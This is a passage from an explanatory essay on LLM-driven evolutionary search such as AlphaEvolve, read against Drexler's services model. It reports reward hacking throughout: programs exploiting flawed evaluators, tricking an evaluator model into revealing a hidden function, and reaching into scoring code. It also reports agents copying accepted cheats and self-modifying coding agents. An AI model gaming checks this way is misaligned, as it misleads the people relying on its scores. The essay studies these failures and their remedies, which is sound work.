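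Selection doesn't filter out a flaw that leaves the score unchanged. Suppose that one edit in 100 introduces the security hole, that no test triggers it, and that no later edit removes it. If the winning program is built from 15 edits, the chance that it contains the hole is 1 − 0.99¹⁵, or about 14%. The chance would be the same if the loop had picked 15 of the model's edits without scoring them. A flaw that raises the score is worse, because the loop will favour programs that have it and show them to the model as examples to build on.

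Selection also can't make up for programs that the proposer never writes. If a model tends to avoid a certain kind of solution, or performs below its ability, the loop will return the best of the programs the model did write. For many open problems nobody knows the highest possible score, so the client would have no sign that anything was missing.

As a remedy, Drexler recommended having several different systems propose answers and others criticise them, since a single honest critic can expose a deception. AlphaEvolve's original proposers, Gemini Flash and Gemini Pro, came from one family and may well have shared the same faults. But the loop can work with other models. CodeEvolve, an open-source system separate from Salesforce's system of the same name, used models whose weights anyone can download and matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks. Customers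 of Google's service have to choose a proposer from Google's list, but they run the evaluator themselves, so they could have another developer's model inspect each program before it receives a score.

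## What happens when the evaluator is wrong?

An evolutionary search keeps the programs its evaluator scores highly, so in practice the evaluator defines the task, however fully the client describes it in the prompt. If the evaluator has a flaw, a program may score well without solving the problem the client had in mind. This is evaluator exploitation, which most researchers call reward hacking.

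The evaluator can override even a clear instruction in the prompt. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* describes a test on a problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. The problem is to find the fewest rectangular tiles that can cover a square grid while leaving exactly one square uncovered in every row and column. The prompt specified a method that works on grids of every size, but the evaluator tested only sizes that are perfect squares, such as 36. AlphaEvolve found the best possible tilings for those sizes, but its results for other sizes were inconsistent.

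### How a rare flaw becomes the result

A software test that wrongly passes one bad program in 1,000 would satisfy many engineers. A search loop is less forgiving, because it generates many programs and returns the one with the highest score. Suppose that each proposal has the same independent chance *p* of exploiting a flaw. The chance that a run of *n* programs includes at least one exploit is

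1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If *p* is one in 1,000, the chance grows quickly with the length of the run:

| Programs in the run | Chance of at least one exploit |
|---|---|
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 10,000 | 99.995% |

Google's service allows up to 100,000 programs. Over 10,000 programs, a client who wanted to keep the chance that at least one fools the evaluator below 1% would need an evaluator that only about one program in a million could fool.

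The assumption of independence fails once the first exploit appears. An exploit often scores far above legitimate programs because it skips the difficult part of the task, so it soon becomes a parent. Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada (2026), in *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*, warn that one such program can dominate parent selection and make the rest of the search meaningless. Dividing the population into islands, as FunSearch did, delays this but may not prevent it, since FunSearch also copied leading programs between islands.

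### Sixty-seven mathematical problems

Bogdan Georgiev, Javier Gómez-Serrano, Terence Tao and Adam Zsolt Wagner, who ran the tiling test, tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems in analysis, combinatorics, geometry and number theory. Setting up a problem usually took no more than a few hours. In "search mode", each program AlphaEvolve evolves looks for a single construction, such as the tightest packing of 11 cubes. In "generalizer mode", AlphaEvolve evolves a program that has to produce a good construction for any size of the problem, and the evaluator averages the program's scores over many sizes.

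AlphaEvolve matched the best known result on most of the problems and beat it on several. It packed 11 unit cubes into a larger cube with sides of 2.895, where the previous best was 2.912. It also placed 112 points on a 64 × 64 grid so that no three form an isosceles triangle. Earlier researchers had suspected 112 was possible but had reached only 110 after months of attempts.

Generalizer mode was harder to use but gave some of the results that Georgiev and colleagues found most exciting. One problem concerns Kakeya sets in a space with finitely many points. A Kakeya set contains a line in every direction. AlphaEvolve found a new construction in three dimensions, Google's reasoning system Deep Think proved it correct, and AlphaProof turned the argument into a proof that a computer could check. AlphaEvolve also found constructions in four and five dimensions, but the mathematicians had to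 check Deep Think's proofs of those by hand.

The system also failed many times. It found no counterexample to several well-known conjectures. On a problem about sequences of +1s and −1s, where the longest possible sequence has 1,160 terms, it reached 200 terms without help and 380 after a hint. Advice from experts in the subject almost always led to much better results.

Georgiev and colleagues also report a "cheating phenomenon", in which AlphaEvolve exploited loopholes in the setup. On the first problem they tried, they let it propose any mathematical function and used numerical integration to score it. The search always ended with a wildly irregular function that the integration method measured wrongly, producing an impossibly high score. Looking back, they said they would restrict the search to step functions with fixed step sizes, as they had done successfully on similar problems.

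The researchers found another loophole when they used AlphaEvolve to study the fewest triangles a graph can contain, given how many edges it has. AlphaEvolve supplied 100 graphs, and the evaluator plotted them as points, joined the points with straight lines and measured the area underneath, with a smaller area scoring better. But the true curve bulges upwards in places, so a straight line between two valid points can pass through values that no graph can have. AlphaEvolve placed its points to exploit this. After the researchers replaced the straight lines with lines that provably never fall below the true curve, the search converged on the correct answer.

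They noticed the mistake because the score was better than the proven optimum, an alarm that open problems lack.

A surprising result can also be right, so rejecting every unexpected score would hide some discoveries. On a problem about polynomials, AlphaEvolve's results disagreed with what the researchers believed was the complete answer. They investigated and found that they had overlooked the requirement that the polynomial's roots sum to zero. They proposed two corrected inequalities, which another mathematician later proved.

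Their most artificial experiment had a language model inside the evaluator. AlphaEvolve had to write programs that identified a hidden function, partly by questioning a cheap model that had been given the function and told not to reveal it. The evolved programs found ways of asking that made the model reveal the function. The researchers then limited the model to yes-or-no answers. This stopped the leak, but the model often answered incorrectly, and the final programs were less reliable than the researchers had hoped.

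On other problems, the researchers blocked loopholes in advance. When searching for a polygon with many equal distances between its corners, they penalized polygons with any two corners very close together, because crowding the corners would have made the distances almost equal without solving the problem. They knew the subject well enough to foresee this loophole.

### The AI CUDA Engineer

Exploitation can be harder to spot in engineering, where no theorem rules out particular scores. In February 2025, the Japanese startup Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which combined language models with evolutionary search to write CUDA kernels, small programs that run calculations on Nvidia's graphics processors. Sakana claimed its kernels ran 10 to 100 times as fast as the usual ones in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library.

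That month, Import AI (2025), a newsletter on AI research, reported that a Twitter user had examined some of the kernels and found that they were bogus. A flaw in how the evaluation code handled memory had let the kernels avoid the check for correct answers. Sakana confirmed this in a statement printed in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, said that the system could also find other exploits in the benchmark's tasks, and apologised to readers.

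The revised paper, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (2025), presents a new evaluator called robust-kbench. It tests each kernel with several kinds of input and several starting states, and it can check the calculations used to train a neural network as well as those used to run one. The original speedups had depended partly on flaws in the earlier evaluator, but Sakana's search still produced useful kernels under the stricter tests, and more attempts still led to faster ones.

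Improving the evaluator does not solve the problem permanently. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1*, which describes a benchmark for the same kind of program, lists programs that passed without doing the required calculation and others that made the timer give wrong readings. The benchmark's developers found that after they fixed the known exploits, new ones appeared and were often harder to detect.

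### How often searches end in an exploit

For *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (2026), Oved, Pony and colleagues audited 600 search runs and counted how often the best program in a run was an exploit. They used OpenEvolve and two other search systems with the language model GPT-5 mini. Each system made 40 runs of 200 steps on each of five tasks.

| Task | What the evaluator accepted | Runs whose best program did this |
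|---|---|---|
| Ordering database transactions | A schedule with 3 of the 300 transactions | 3 of 120 |
| Sending data between clouds | A plan that delivered nothing | 2 of 113 |
| Sending data between clouds | A plan that misstated its own price | 2 of 113 |
| Serving requests to language models | A server that answered 2% of requests | 22 of 120 |
| Packing circles in a square | Nothing invalid | 0 of 120 |
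| Placing points to avoid small triangles | Nothing invalid | 0 of 120 |

If every proposal had the same independent chance of being an exploit, 22 runs out of 120 would correspond to about one exploit per 1,000 proposals, the rate in the example above. The figure for database transactions would correspond to about one in 8,000. These estimates are rough because the counts include only runs that ended with an exploit ranked first.

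Even the low rate distorted the results. On database transactions, one of the search systems appeared to do 5.06 times as well as repeated sampling, but the winning program had left out 99% of the transactions. After Oved and colleagues excluded such programs, the ratio fell to 1.02. In the worst run, the 69 highest-scoring programs all used the same exploit.

The rate also depends on the model. Repeating the three software tasks with Gemini 2.5 Flash produced no exploits among the winning programs for database transactions, but three exploits in which a plan for sending data between clouds misstated its price. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in AI evaluation, advises against combining such rates into a single figure because they depend on the task and the setup. It cites a benchmark on which DeepSeek-V3 exploited flaws in 0.6% of cases and a related model, trained further by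 reinforcement learning, did so in 13.9%.

There is no comparable count for AlphaEvolve itself, but *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* reports that exploitation often caused AlphaEvolve users' experiments to fail. One user's search defined its own kind of list, in which "length" had a different meaning. A separate language model reviewed each experiment before it began and caught many common loopholes, but new ones regularly emerged during the search.

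### Whether a program database spreads exploits

Selection alone could explain the 69 matching programs, since the database keeps high scorers whether or not the proposer tends to imitate them. An experiment on teams of agents suggests that imitation could make the problem worse. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so no correct program could pass every test. The instructions forbade code aimed at particular tests and told agents to stop and explain if they could not finish the task.

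Most of the experiments used the model GPT-5.6 Luna. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of their work, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat that the automatic check had accepted, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. When an AI reviewer judged the work, it rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who saw them (34%) still cheated.

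Vaid offers two explanations for why agents copied cheats. First, agents may take an accepted cheat as permission. They copied the same code more often when the record marked it as accepted, and telling them that code which passed the visible tests would be accepted led many to cheat even without an example. Second, the record shows agents how to cheat, because it contains working code for a test that can't be passed without cheating. This would explain why they copied rejected cheats too.

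A program database resembles that record in both respects. It shows the proposer earlier programs with their scores, and a high score is at least as clear a sign of approval as the word "accepted". The proposer's instructions also tell it to build on those programs. An exploit in the database therefore plausibly makes the proposer more likely to write similar ones, but this is an inference, because Vaid did not test a program database.

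Some differences would weaken the effect. Vaid's agents could pass only by cheating, whereas an honest program in AlphaEvolve usually gets some score and can be improved. Models also differ in how they respond to a faulty test. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. The databases also differ in a way that could help or hurt, because a search loop rarely shows the proposer a low-scoring program. Exploits that the evaluator catches should mostly disappear from the proposer's view, while those the evaluator misses should appear repeatedly.

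### Whether exploitation breaks the limit on the task

Drexler's services were meant to pursue a bounded task and then stop. An exploit in the triangle problem does not break that limit. The client asked for the smallest area under a set of lines, and AlphaEvolve found it and stopped on time without taking up a new goal. The mistake was in how the client translated a mathematical question into a score, and it would have occurred with a conventional optimiser too.

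*EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for exploitation by coding agents, similarly found much higher rates of exploitation on ambiguous problems, where the tests contradicted the instructions or arbitrarily accepted only one of several correct answers. On some of these problems, an agent could hardly pass without writing the expected answers into its program.

Exploits that interfere with the evaluator are different because they reach something the client never meant the programs to touch. In *Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery* (2026), some programs for sending data between clouds searched the running software for the code that scored them and tried to use it to choose their answers. Sakana's kernels avoided the correctness check through a flaw in memory handling. Such programs break the limit on effects in the world, even if they affect only the evaluator's own machine.

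NIST, the US standards agency, makes a similar distinction when it advises people who test AI models that scoring must both capture what they intend and resist subversion. A client can make scoring resist subversion largely through isolation, such as sandboxing, without knowing much about the subject. But the client has to understand the problem to make the scoring capture what they intend.

So the task limit holds, but it confines the system to the task defined by the evaluator, which may not be the one the client wanted. AlphaEvolve leaves most of the specification to the client, so the practical value of the limit depends on how well the client writes evaluators. A bad evaluator won't turn the search into an agent with open-ended goals, but it can lead the client to use a faulty program because it scored highly.

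### Remedies and what they cost

*Exact verification* is the most reliable remedy where the problem allows it. In the audit, the evaluators for the two mathematical tasks checked every answer for validity, and none of the 240 winning programs was an exploit. Such checks are fast for packing circles in a square but can be slow for other problems. For a problem about how quickly a function and its Fourier transform can settle to positive values, Georgiev and colleagues compared a fast evaluator that rounded its numbers and could be exploited with a slower one that used exact fractions. An exact evaluator that takes ten times as long can check only a tenth as many candidates in the same computing time.

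A client can also use the fast evaluator during the search and the exact one only on promising programs. Oved and colleagues re-ran a program only if its score would have made it the best valid one so far, which meant about six repeats per run instead of 200. Doing this during the search would also keep exploits from becoming parents. But a second check can miss errors it isn't designed to detect. Re-running the plans that misstated their prices gave the same false prices, and the researchers caught them only by comparing the network data in each plan with the real data.

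*Held-out tests* use data that the search has never seen. Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention* recommends them for winning programs after a run, and Google's researchers tested the scheduling rule for its data centres this way. This adds little work because only a few programs need testing, but a failure comes to light only after the search has spent its budget. If clients keep running new searches until a program passes, the held-out test gradually becomes part of the selection and loses some of its value. A program that exploits a flaw shared by the search's tests and the held-out tests will still pass both.

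Google Cloud also advises clients to reject programs that use certain risky commands or change code outside the marked blocks, and to increase the penalty when programs ignore a constraint. These checks take almost no time. In *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (2026), a system for writing graphics-processor code, the agents can edit the kernel but not the benchmark, the data or the reference answers. These rules protect the evaluator from interference, but they don't correct a score that measures the wrong thing.

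A cruder rule is to discard results that look too good. In *Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery*, legitimate programs reached scores of about 0.01 and exploits usually exceeded 0.015, so the researchers removed everything above 0.015. This takes no extra work, but it would miss a modest exploit and discard a real breakthrough.

*Review by another model* is more flexible. In Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada's Vesper, a separate agent reads each candidate that passes evaluation, and any it judges to be an exploit cannot become a parent. This adds an agent session for every passing candidate, which could cost more than writing the program. Suppose the reviewer misses one exploit in 172, as Vaid's did, and one proposal in 1,000 is an exploit. Review then reduces the chance that at least one exploit gets through in a run of 10,000 programs from near certainty to about 6%.

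That estimate is optimistic, because a search can increasingly produce outputs that its reviewer wrongly approves. *AI Finds A Way* describes an evolutionary search for prompts that make a language model respond unsafely. A second model scored the responses, and the search drifted towards strange prompts that produced harmless responses which the second model scored as unsafe. The researchers got better results from a judge that compared responses with each other instead of scoring them one at a time.

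*Human review before deployment* catches problems that nobody thought to test for, as the outside user did with Sakana's kernels. It happens after the search, so it doesn't slow the search down, but it may delay use of the result by hours or days. The delay depends on what the reviewer has to read. Google's scheduling rule is one line long. Programs from AlphaEvolve's search mode are often hard to interpret, but a mathematician can ignore the program and check the packing or set of points it found. With a kernel or scheduler of several hundred lines, the reviewer has to read the code, because the client will use the program itself. If the reviewer finds an exploit, the client has to repair the evaluator and pay for another search.

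## Does it stay bounded when it improves AI itself?

A faulty program from a search normally affects only the client who uses it. But Google has also applied AlphaEvolve to the software and chips that train Gemini, which proposes AlphaEvolve's programs, so one search can help build the model used in later ones. Each run still stops on time, but its settings don't limit how many rounds of improvement can follow.

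### Drexler's account of recursive improvement

Drexler expected this kind of feedback and built his model around it. In the introduction to his report, he reasoned that advances in AI will let people automate and speed up human tasks one after another. These tasks include the parts of AI research that haven't been automated yet, so AI will speed up AI research too and may eventually take over all of it. In section 1, he added that the mechanisms behind a possible intelligence explosion were already at work. He thought people waiting for a self-improving agent had become complacent about how soon very capable AI might arrive.

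In Section 10's account of AI improvement, researchers produce general components and training methods, and developers combine these into systems for particular tasks. One such system may itself build AI systems, and the same research process will later produce its replacement. Because the work is spread over many loosely connected projects, Drexler saw "no locus of activity" that anyone could call self-improvement. Individual systems in his model have limits, but he expected the research process to increase progress per hour of human work "without obvious bound".

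Drexler accepted that "self modification" can be a natural description when new code automatically replaces the old version, but he preferred that developers build upgrades centrally and test them before release. In practice, the two approaches differ in whether anyone checks a new version before it replaces the old one.

### Participation, guidance and monitoring

Competition might push developers to take people out of AI research because people are slow. In section 24, Drexler replied that people can have three different roles in it:

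- *Participation* means carrying out a step inside the research loop, which may have to wait for the person to finish.
- *Guidance* means setting objectives and judging results, for example by seeing how well a new component works in applications.
- *Monitoring* means watching the flow of information, the use of resources and the abilities of finished components, so that people can step in if something looks dangerous.

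Of the three, only participation has to slow the loop, so developers could automate participation and keep the other two. Drexler also separated basic AI technology, such as algorithms and training methods, from applications. A loop that improves the basic technology "need not have direct effects on the world", and people can take more care over the applications they build from that technology.

The argument is weaker for monitoring than for guidance. A monitor needs time to understand what the loop has produced. If research becomes ten times faster and monitoring doesn't, people must either check a tenth of the share they checked before or make the loop wait. Drexler expected AI critics to help with the checking, but left what monitors should look for to later safety research.

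### AlphaEvolve's work on Gemini and Google's chips

Training Gemini involves multiplying very large matrices. The kernel that runs this calculation on a chip first divides each matrix into tiles. The best tile size depends on the shape of the matrices and the memory of the chip, and engineers had written rules by hand for choosing it. Novikov and colleagues used AlphaEvolve to evolve a better rule. The evaluator timed each candidate on real TPUs, Google's AI chips. The researchers collected matrix shapes from people who used the kernel, ran the search on half of the shapes and kept the other half for testing.

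The new rule made the kernel 23% faster on average than the experts' rule had, and reduced Gemini's total training time by 1%. The search took days, compared with several months of engineering work according to the white paper, or "weeks" according to the researchers' announcement.

Judging from the two percentages, the kernel probably accounted for only a small part of training. A program that runs 23% faster takes about 19% less time. If that saved 1% of the total, the kernel took up about 5% of training time before the change, and even an instantaneous kernel would save only about another 4%. This estimate is rough, because the average speedup over all the shapes may not match the speedup for the mix that Gemini's training uses.

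AlphaEvolve also simplified an arithmetic circuit in the TPU by removing unnecessary bits. Google included the change in an upcoming chip, but would probably have made it anyway, because software used later in the design process found the same improvement independently. In the May 2026 update from Novikov and colleagues, Google's chief scientist Jeff Dean describes a circuit "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that Google built it into its next generation of TPUs, though he doesn't say whether it is the same one. By then Google was using AlphaEvolve regularly in TPU design, but the update has no newer figure for Gemini's training time. Outside Google, Klarna used AlphaEvolve to double the training speed of one of its largest transformer models.

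People were involved before and after each of Google's searches. A third project in the table sped up the attention calculation in a widely used model by 32%.

| Component | What people asked for | Automatic test | Human check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini kernel | Shorter running time | Timing on real chips | Five people, including Dean, reviewed the work |
| TPU circuit | Less area and power, with the same function | Checks that the function had not changed | Chip designers verified the result |
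| Attention code | Shorter running time | Comparison with the original code on random inputs | Experts confirmed that it was correct for all inputs |

In Drexler's terms, people guided these projects by choosing the targets and scores, and they participated by verifying the results. Novikov and colleagues don't say who approved each deployment or what would have been grounds for refusing one.

The kernel is also relatively safe to improve. Changing its tile size leaves the underlying calculation the same, so training becomes cheaper without any intended change in what Gemini learns. A search that altered Gemini's network design or training method could change how Gemini behaves. Novikov and colleagues suggest training the next models to reproduce what the current ones achieve with AlphaEvolve's help. That would put search results directly into a future proposer's weights, perhaps including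 unnoticed exploits of the evaluator.

### How small savings compound

Novikov and colleagues described the gains in 2025 as moderate, with "on the order of months" between one version of AlphaEvolve and an improved successor. Suppose each round removes 1% of the remaining training time. After *n* rounds, the share of the original time still needed is

0.99ⁿ

This falls to one half after about 69 rounds, so doubling efficiency would take about 17 years at three months per round.

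Faster training could also shorten the rounds. If a round consisted entirely of training, each would be 1% shorter than the one before, and the first 69 would take as long as 50 of the original rounds, or 12 and a half years. If this continued forever, infinitely many rounds would fit into 25 years. This is a small mathematical version of the intelligence explosion, and it assumes that training time can always be cut by another 1%.

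The kernel shows why that assumption is doubtful. With only about 4% left to save, engineers soon have to find something else to improve. If each saving were half the size of the previous one, even an endless series would save less than 2% in total.

But engineers can work on many targets at once. If they found ten separate 1% savings in every three-month round, efficiency would double in seven rounds, or less than two years. The overall speed therefore depends heavily on how many useful targets people can find and write good evaluators for, and a shorter time limit on each search would do little to reduce it.

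### Agents that rewrite their own code

In Google's projects, AlphaEvolve developed a separate product, such as a kernel or circuit. Some newer systems remove this separation. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a theoretical "Gödel machine" that would rewrite its own code whenever it could prove that the change was an improvement. Such proofs are rarely possible in practice, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced them with tests.

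Their system starts with one coding agent, which consists of a language model and the software that gives it tools and instructions. In each round:

1. The system selects a parent from an archive of agents, favouring those that score well and have few offspring.
2. The parent reads the logs of its own test results and proposes a new feature for itself.
3. The parent writes the feature into a copy of its own code.
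4. The system tests the new agent on programming tasks and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code.

After 80 rounds, the share of tasks solved on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, had risen from 20% to 50%. In a separate run on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The new features included more precise editing tools and a procedure that made several attempts and chose the best. These features also helped when the agent used other language models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original agent solved 19% of a set of SWE-bench tasks, while the evolved agent solved 59.5%.

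The new agent could become the developer in a later round without a person approving it, but many other limits remained. The language model's weights never changed, and the agents couldn't alter the archive or how the system chose parents. They ran in sandboxes with time limits, and the researchers monitored their changes and kept a record of every version. A run on SWE-bench lasted about two weeks.

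In a comparison where the original agent made all the modifications, progress soon levelled off. This is evidence that better tools help make still better tools, as Drexler's model also predicts. But the developer was never upgraded in this comparison, so the result isn't evidence that automatic replacement works better than having people test each improved developer before using it.

The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes several successors that go further. The Huxley-Gödel Machine takes into account how productive all of an agent's descendants are, and Live-SWE-Agent changes its own tools while it works on a task.

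*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes another successor, which can also rewrite its improvement procedure. In the original system, a fixed piece of software turned test results into instructions for the next change. The new system combines the part that does the task and the part that makes modifications in one program, which can rewrite both. It did about as well as the original system on coding and much better on two other kinds of task. Its score for predicting whether conferences had accepted research papers rose from 0 to 0.71, compared with 0.63 for an existing hand-built reviewer. Part of the gain came from learning to give answers in the required format, which the starting agent had failed to do.

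The improved procedure also carried over to a new task. The modifying agents that had evolved on paper review and robotics could build better agents for grading mathematics, where the original modifying agent had made almost no progress. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the system can improve its ability to improve, but say they haven't yet shown unbounded or self-accelerating progress. The language model, the tests and, in the main experiments, the method of choosing parents were still fixed.

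### Training the proposer during a search

AlphaEvolve's proposer keeps the same weights throughout a run. *ThetaEvolve* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2025) instead used reinforcement learning to train the proposer during the search on the scores of its own programs. The proposer was an open model with 8 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading models. The system set new records on two mathematical problems, including packing 26 circles into a square, where it slightly improved on AlphaEvolve's result.

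The small model also beat AlphaEvolve at circle packing without any training during the search, so the record doesn't show that changing the weights was necessary. Training consistently improved the results in comparisons on four problems with two small models, which is better evidence that changing the weights helps. A trained model also made faster progress on problems it hadn't trained on.

Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, took the idea further with a method called TTT-Discover. Ordinary reinforcement learning raises a model's average score, but a search needs only one excellent program. They therefore trained the proposer to increase

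log E[exp(β*R*)]

where *R* is a program's score, E is the average over the programs the proposer writes, and β controls how much the best ones count. Suppose one proposer always scores 5, while another scores 10 once in ten attempts and 0 the rest of the time. The second averages only 1. With β set to 1, however, its value under this formula is about 7.7, compared with 5 for the first, so the training would favour the proposer that occasionally does very well.

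Each run had 50 training steps with 512 attempts per step, and cost about $500. The proposer was an open model, gpt-oss-120b.

| Problem | Best human result | Best earlier AI result | TTT-Discover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős's minimum overlap problem (lower is better) | 0.380927 | 0.380924, by AlphaEvolve | 0.380876 |
| Kernel on an A100 chip (microseconds) | 4,531 | none given | 2,198 |
| Kernel on an H100 chip (microseconds) | 1,371 | none given | 1,161 |
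| Programming contest (higher is better) | 566,997 | 558,026 | 567,062 |
| Removing noise from single-cell data (higher is better) | 0.64 | none given | 0.71 |

These results give developers a practical reason to let the proposer learn during a search. Yuksekgonul and colleagues also ran OpenEvolve with the same model and number of attempts, but its long prompts left too little room for the model's responses, and many were cut off. That comparison may understate what a search with fixed weights can do.

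The training weakens one of AlphaEvolve's safeguards, which is that the proposer can't acquire new tendencies during a run because its weights are fixed. If the evaluator has a flaw, the training may reward the proposer for exploiting it. Wang and colleagues found that useful skills carried over to other problems, so a habit of exploiting evaluators might too, though they did not test this. They state that such systems need an "unhackable evaluator", which is hard to guarantee.

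A developer can avoid much of the risk by discarding the trained model after the run. Yuksekgonul and colleagues regard the model only as a means to one good solution, so the client would receive the kernel and not need the model that wrote it. The product would still be separate from its developer. But a model that has become better at other problems is valuable, so its owner may prefer to keep it.

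Two papers from October 2026 describe more limited designs. *Evolving in Thought Space* presents Guidance-TTT, which trains only a small model that suggests the general direction of each change, avoiding the cost of training the much larger model that writes the solutions. *Can Test-Time Memory Evolution Outperform Test-Time Training for Scientific Discovery?* presents a method that keeps the proposer's weights fixed and builds up a memory of useful strategies instead. Both designs leave the main model unchanged, so developers could sometimes choose the separation Drexler wanted for safety because it saves money.

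### Signs of faster progress in AI

Search loops might also be speeding up AI progress as a whole, but this is hard to establish because developers change many things at once. *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, describes an acceleration in benchmark results that began when, within a few months, developers started using more computing to answer each question, relying more on reinforcement learning, and training models to reason before answering. These changes could account for the acceleration without evolutionary search. One of Epoch AI's measures, in which models had only five attempts to write working code and no outside tools, showed no acceleration, possibly because developers had not focused their recent training on that kind of task.

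Savings like the one from the Gemini kernel would make a model only slightly more capable for the same budget. Suppose a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts unseen text, is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05. A 1% gain in efficiency would then lower the loss by about 0.05%, and doubling efficiency would lower it by only 3.4%. A search loop that discovered a better network design or training method could have a much larger effect.

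### An open-ended process made of bounded runs

Bounded runs can add up to a process with no fixed end and very large effects. The search for a better Gemini kernel had a clear goal and took days, but Google put the result into regular use, where it can speed up the training of one model after another. A sandbox limits what a candidate program can do during the search, but once people adopt the program, its effects depend on where they install it.

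Drexler predicted most of this. He expected feedback in AI research to tighten until progress had "no obvious limits", and warned that this could bring familiar risks, such as misuse and economic disruption, sooner than people expected. He also recognised that an open-ended aim can come from outside the AI systems. A service has no use for ever more power and resources, but he thought it natural for those goals to be "hotly pursued by human organizations" that use services. Google's wish for better models is such an aim, and it can keep the searches going even though it isn't the goal of any single run.

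The evidence so far supports Drexler's claim that AI technology can improve itself without an agent that modifies itself, though only in a modest form. Google's documented gains were small, and people chose the targets and checked the results. The Darwin Gödel Machine and TTT-Discover count against his expectation that developers would see little reason to combine development with use. But neither needed an AGI agent with goals of its own, since people still set the tests and the budget.

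His distinction between basic technology and applications has held up less well. He thought research loops could run quickly because their products need not affect the world directly, but Gemini is both a research tool and a public product. An improvement to its training can reach both uses in the same release, which leaves less room for the careful application stage he had in mind.

Human checks before deployment therefore matter more as the process speeds up. If Google found one saving every three months, its engineers would have three months to examine it. If it found ten in that time, a single team would have about nine days for each.

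## Can such services cover enough tasks to be comprehensive?

Improving training code is a task with a clear score, but much of what people want from AI has no such score. Drexler's model needs services for that work too. He expected a full set of services to include scientific inquiry, engineering design and long-term planning.

### Tiling the space of tasks

In section 39 of his report, Drexler pictured tasks as points in a space, with similar tasks close together. A service covers the region of tasks it can do, like a tile on a floor. Broad services are large tiles, and gaps between tiles are tasks that nobody has built a service for yet.

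He thought the same picture could help software send each task to the right service. Neural networks already represent sentences, images and products as vectors, which are long lists of numbers. A system could represent a task as a vector *t* and each service as a vector *s*, then choose the service with the highest cosine similarity:

cos θ = (*t* · *s*) / (|*t*| |*s*|)

This equals 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction and is usually close to 0 when they are unrelated. The retailer Alibaba was already recommending products by searching vectors this way, across billions of items and customers.

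New kinds of task keep appearing, so whether the services are comprehensive depends on what happens when no existing service can do a task. Drexler imagined a second layer of services as a "backstop", which would build a new service when a task needed one. The first use of that service would therefore be slow and expensive. A third layer would consist of AI research systems, which would be broader and more expensive still. The services could therefore be comprehensive even if many tasks lacked one at any given time, as long as development services could supply it on request.

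AlphaEvolve belongs in the second layer, since it builds products such as Google's scheduling formula. But it can fill a gap only if the task has an evaluator. Other services can fill some of the remaining gaps. For example, a language model can draft a letter without an evaluator.

### Four kinds of evaluator

Search loops work best when a program can check each answer exactly. The Zarankiewicz problem, for example, is to find the most 1s that can go into a grid of 0s and 1s without filling a forbidden block of rows and columns. If the forbidden block is any four cells at the corners of a rectangle, a 3×3 grid can hold at most six 1s. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) applies a search loop based on OpenEvolve to larger cases. Good grids are hard to find, but a program can check one by counting the 1s and looking for forbidden blocks.

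Search loops also work well with simulators, such as the one Google used for data-centre scheduling. Mario Krenn of the Max Planck Institute for the Science of Light suggested simulating microscopes, telescopes and materials too. The result is only as good as the simulator, but a computer can test thousands of designs without anyone building them.

Slow physical experiments are mostly out of reach for these systems. A laboratory testing a drug on leukaemia cells may have to expose them to it for three or four days. One of AlphaEvolve's matrix multiplication programs developed through 15 successive mutations. If each had needed a three-day test, that sequence alone would have taken 45 days. The obstacle is the delay rather than physical testing itself, since AlphaEvolve had no trouble with tests that timed programs on real chips. *Scientific Algorithm Discovery by Augmenting AlphaEvolve with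 Deep Research* (2025) likewise notes that algorithms, unlike work in an automated laboratory, are often quick to evaluate even when they are hard to find.

Other tasks depend on human judgement, such as deciding whether a research paper has answered its question. An expert may need days to review one paper properly, which is too slow for a search loop that produces a thousand drafts. The loop therefore needs a faster substitute for the expert, usually another language model.

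### Frieder's "narrow slice"

When Google announced AlphaEvolve in May 2025, the Oxford mathematician Simon Frieder expected it to help with only a "narrow slice" of mathematical tasks, those that people can present as problems to solve through code. His comment and Krenn's suggestion both appear in Scientific American's *New Google AI Chatbot Tackles Complex Math and Science*.

By late 2026, people had used AlphaEvolve in many more fields, including electricity grids, delivery routes and calculations on encrypted data. But a program could score the results of all these tasks, so they met Frieder's condition.

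Formal proof has expanded the range of automatically checkable tasks more fundamentally. Checking a new proof used to depend on expert readers, but a computer can exactly check proofs written in the language Lean, as with AlphaProof Nexus's solutions to nine Erdős problems. People still have to decide which theorems are worth proving and whether the formal statement matches what they meant. They also want to know why a result is true, and *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* notes that automated systems often produce constructions that give little insight into this.

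### Google's AI co-scientist

Google has also built a system that replaces the fixed evaluator with a model's judgement. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) describes a group of agents that propose and improve scientific hypotheses. A scientist states a goal in ordinary language. One agent proposes hypotheses, another reviews them using web searches, and a third ranks them. A fourth writes new hypotheses based on the leading ones, and the cycle repeats.

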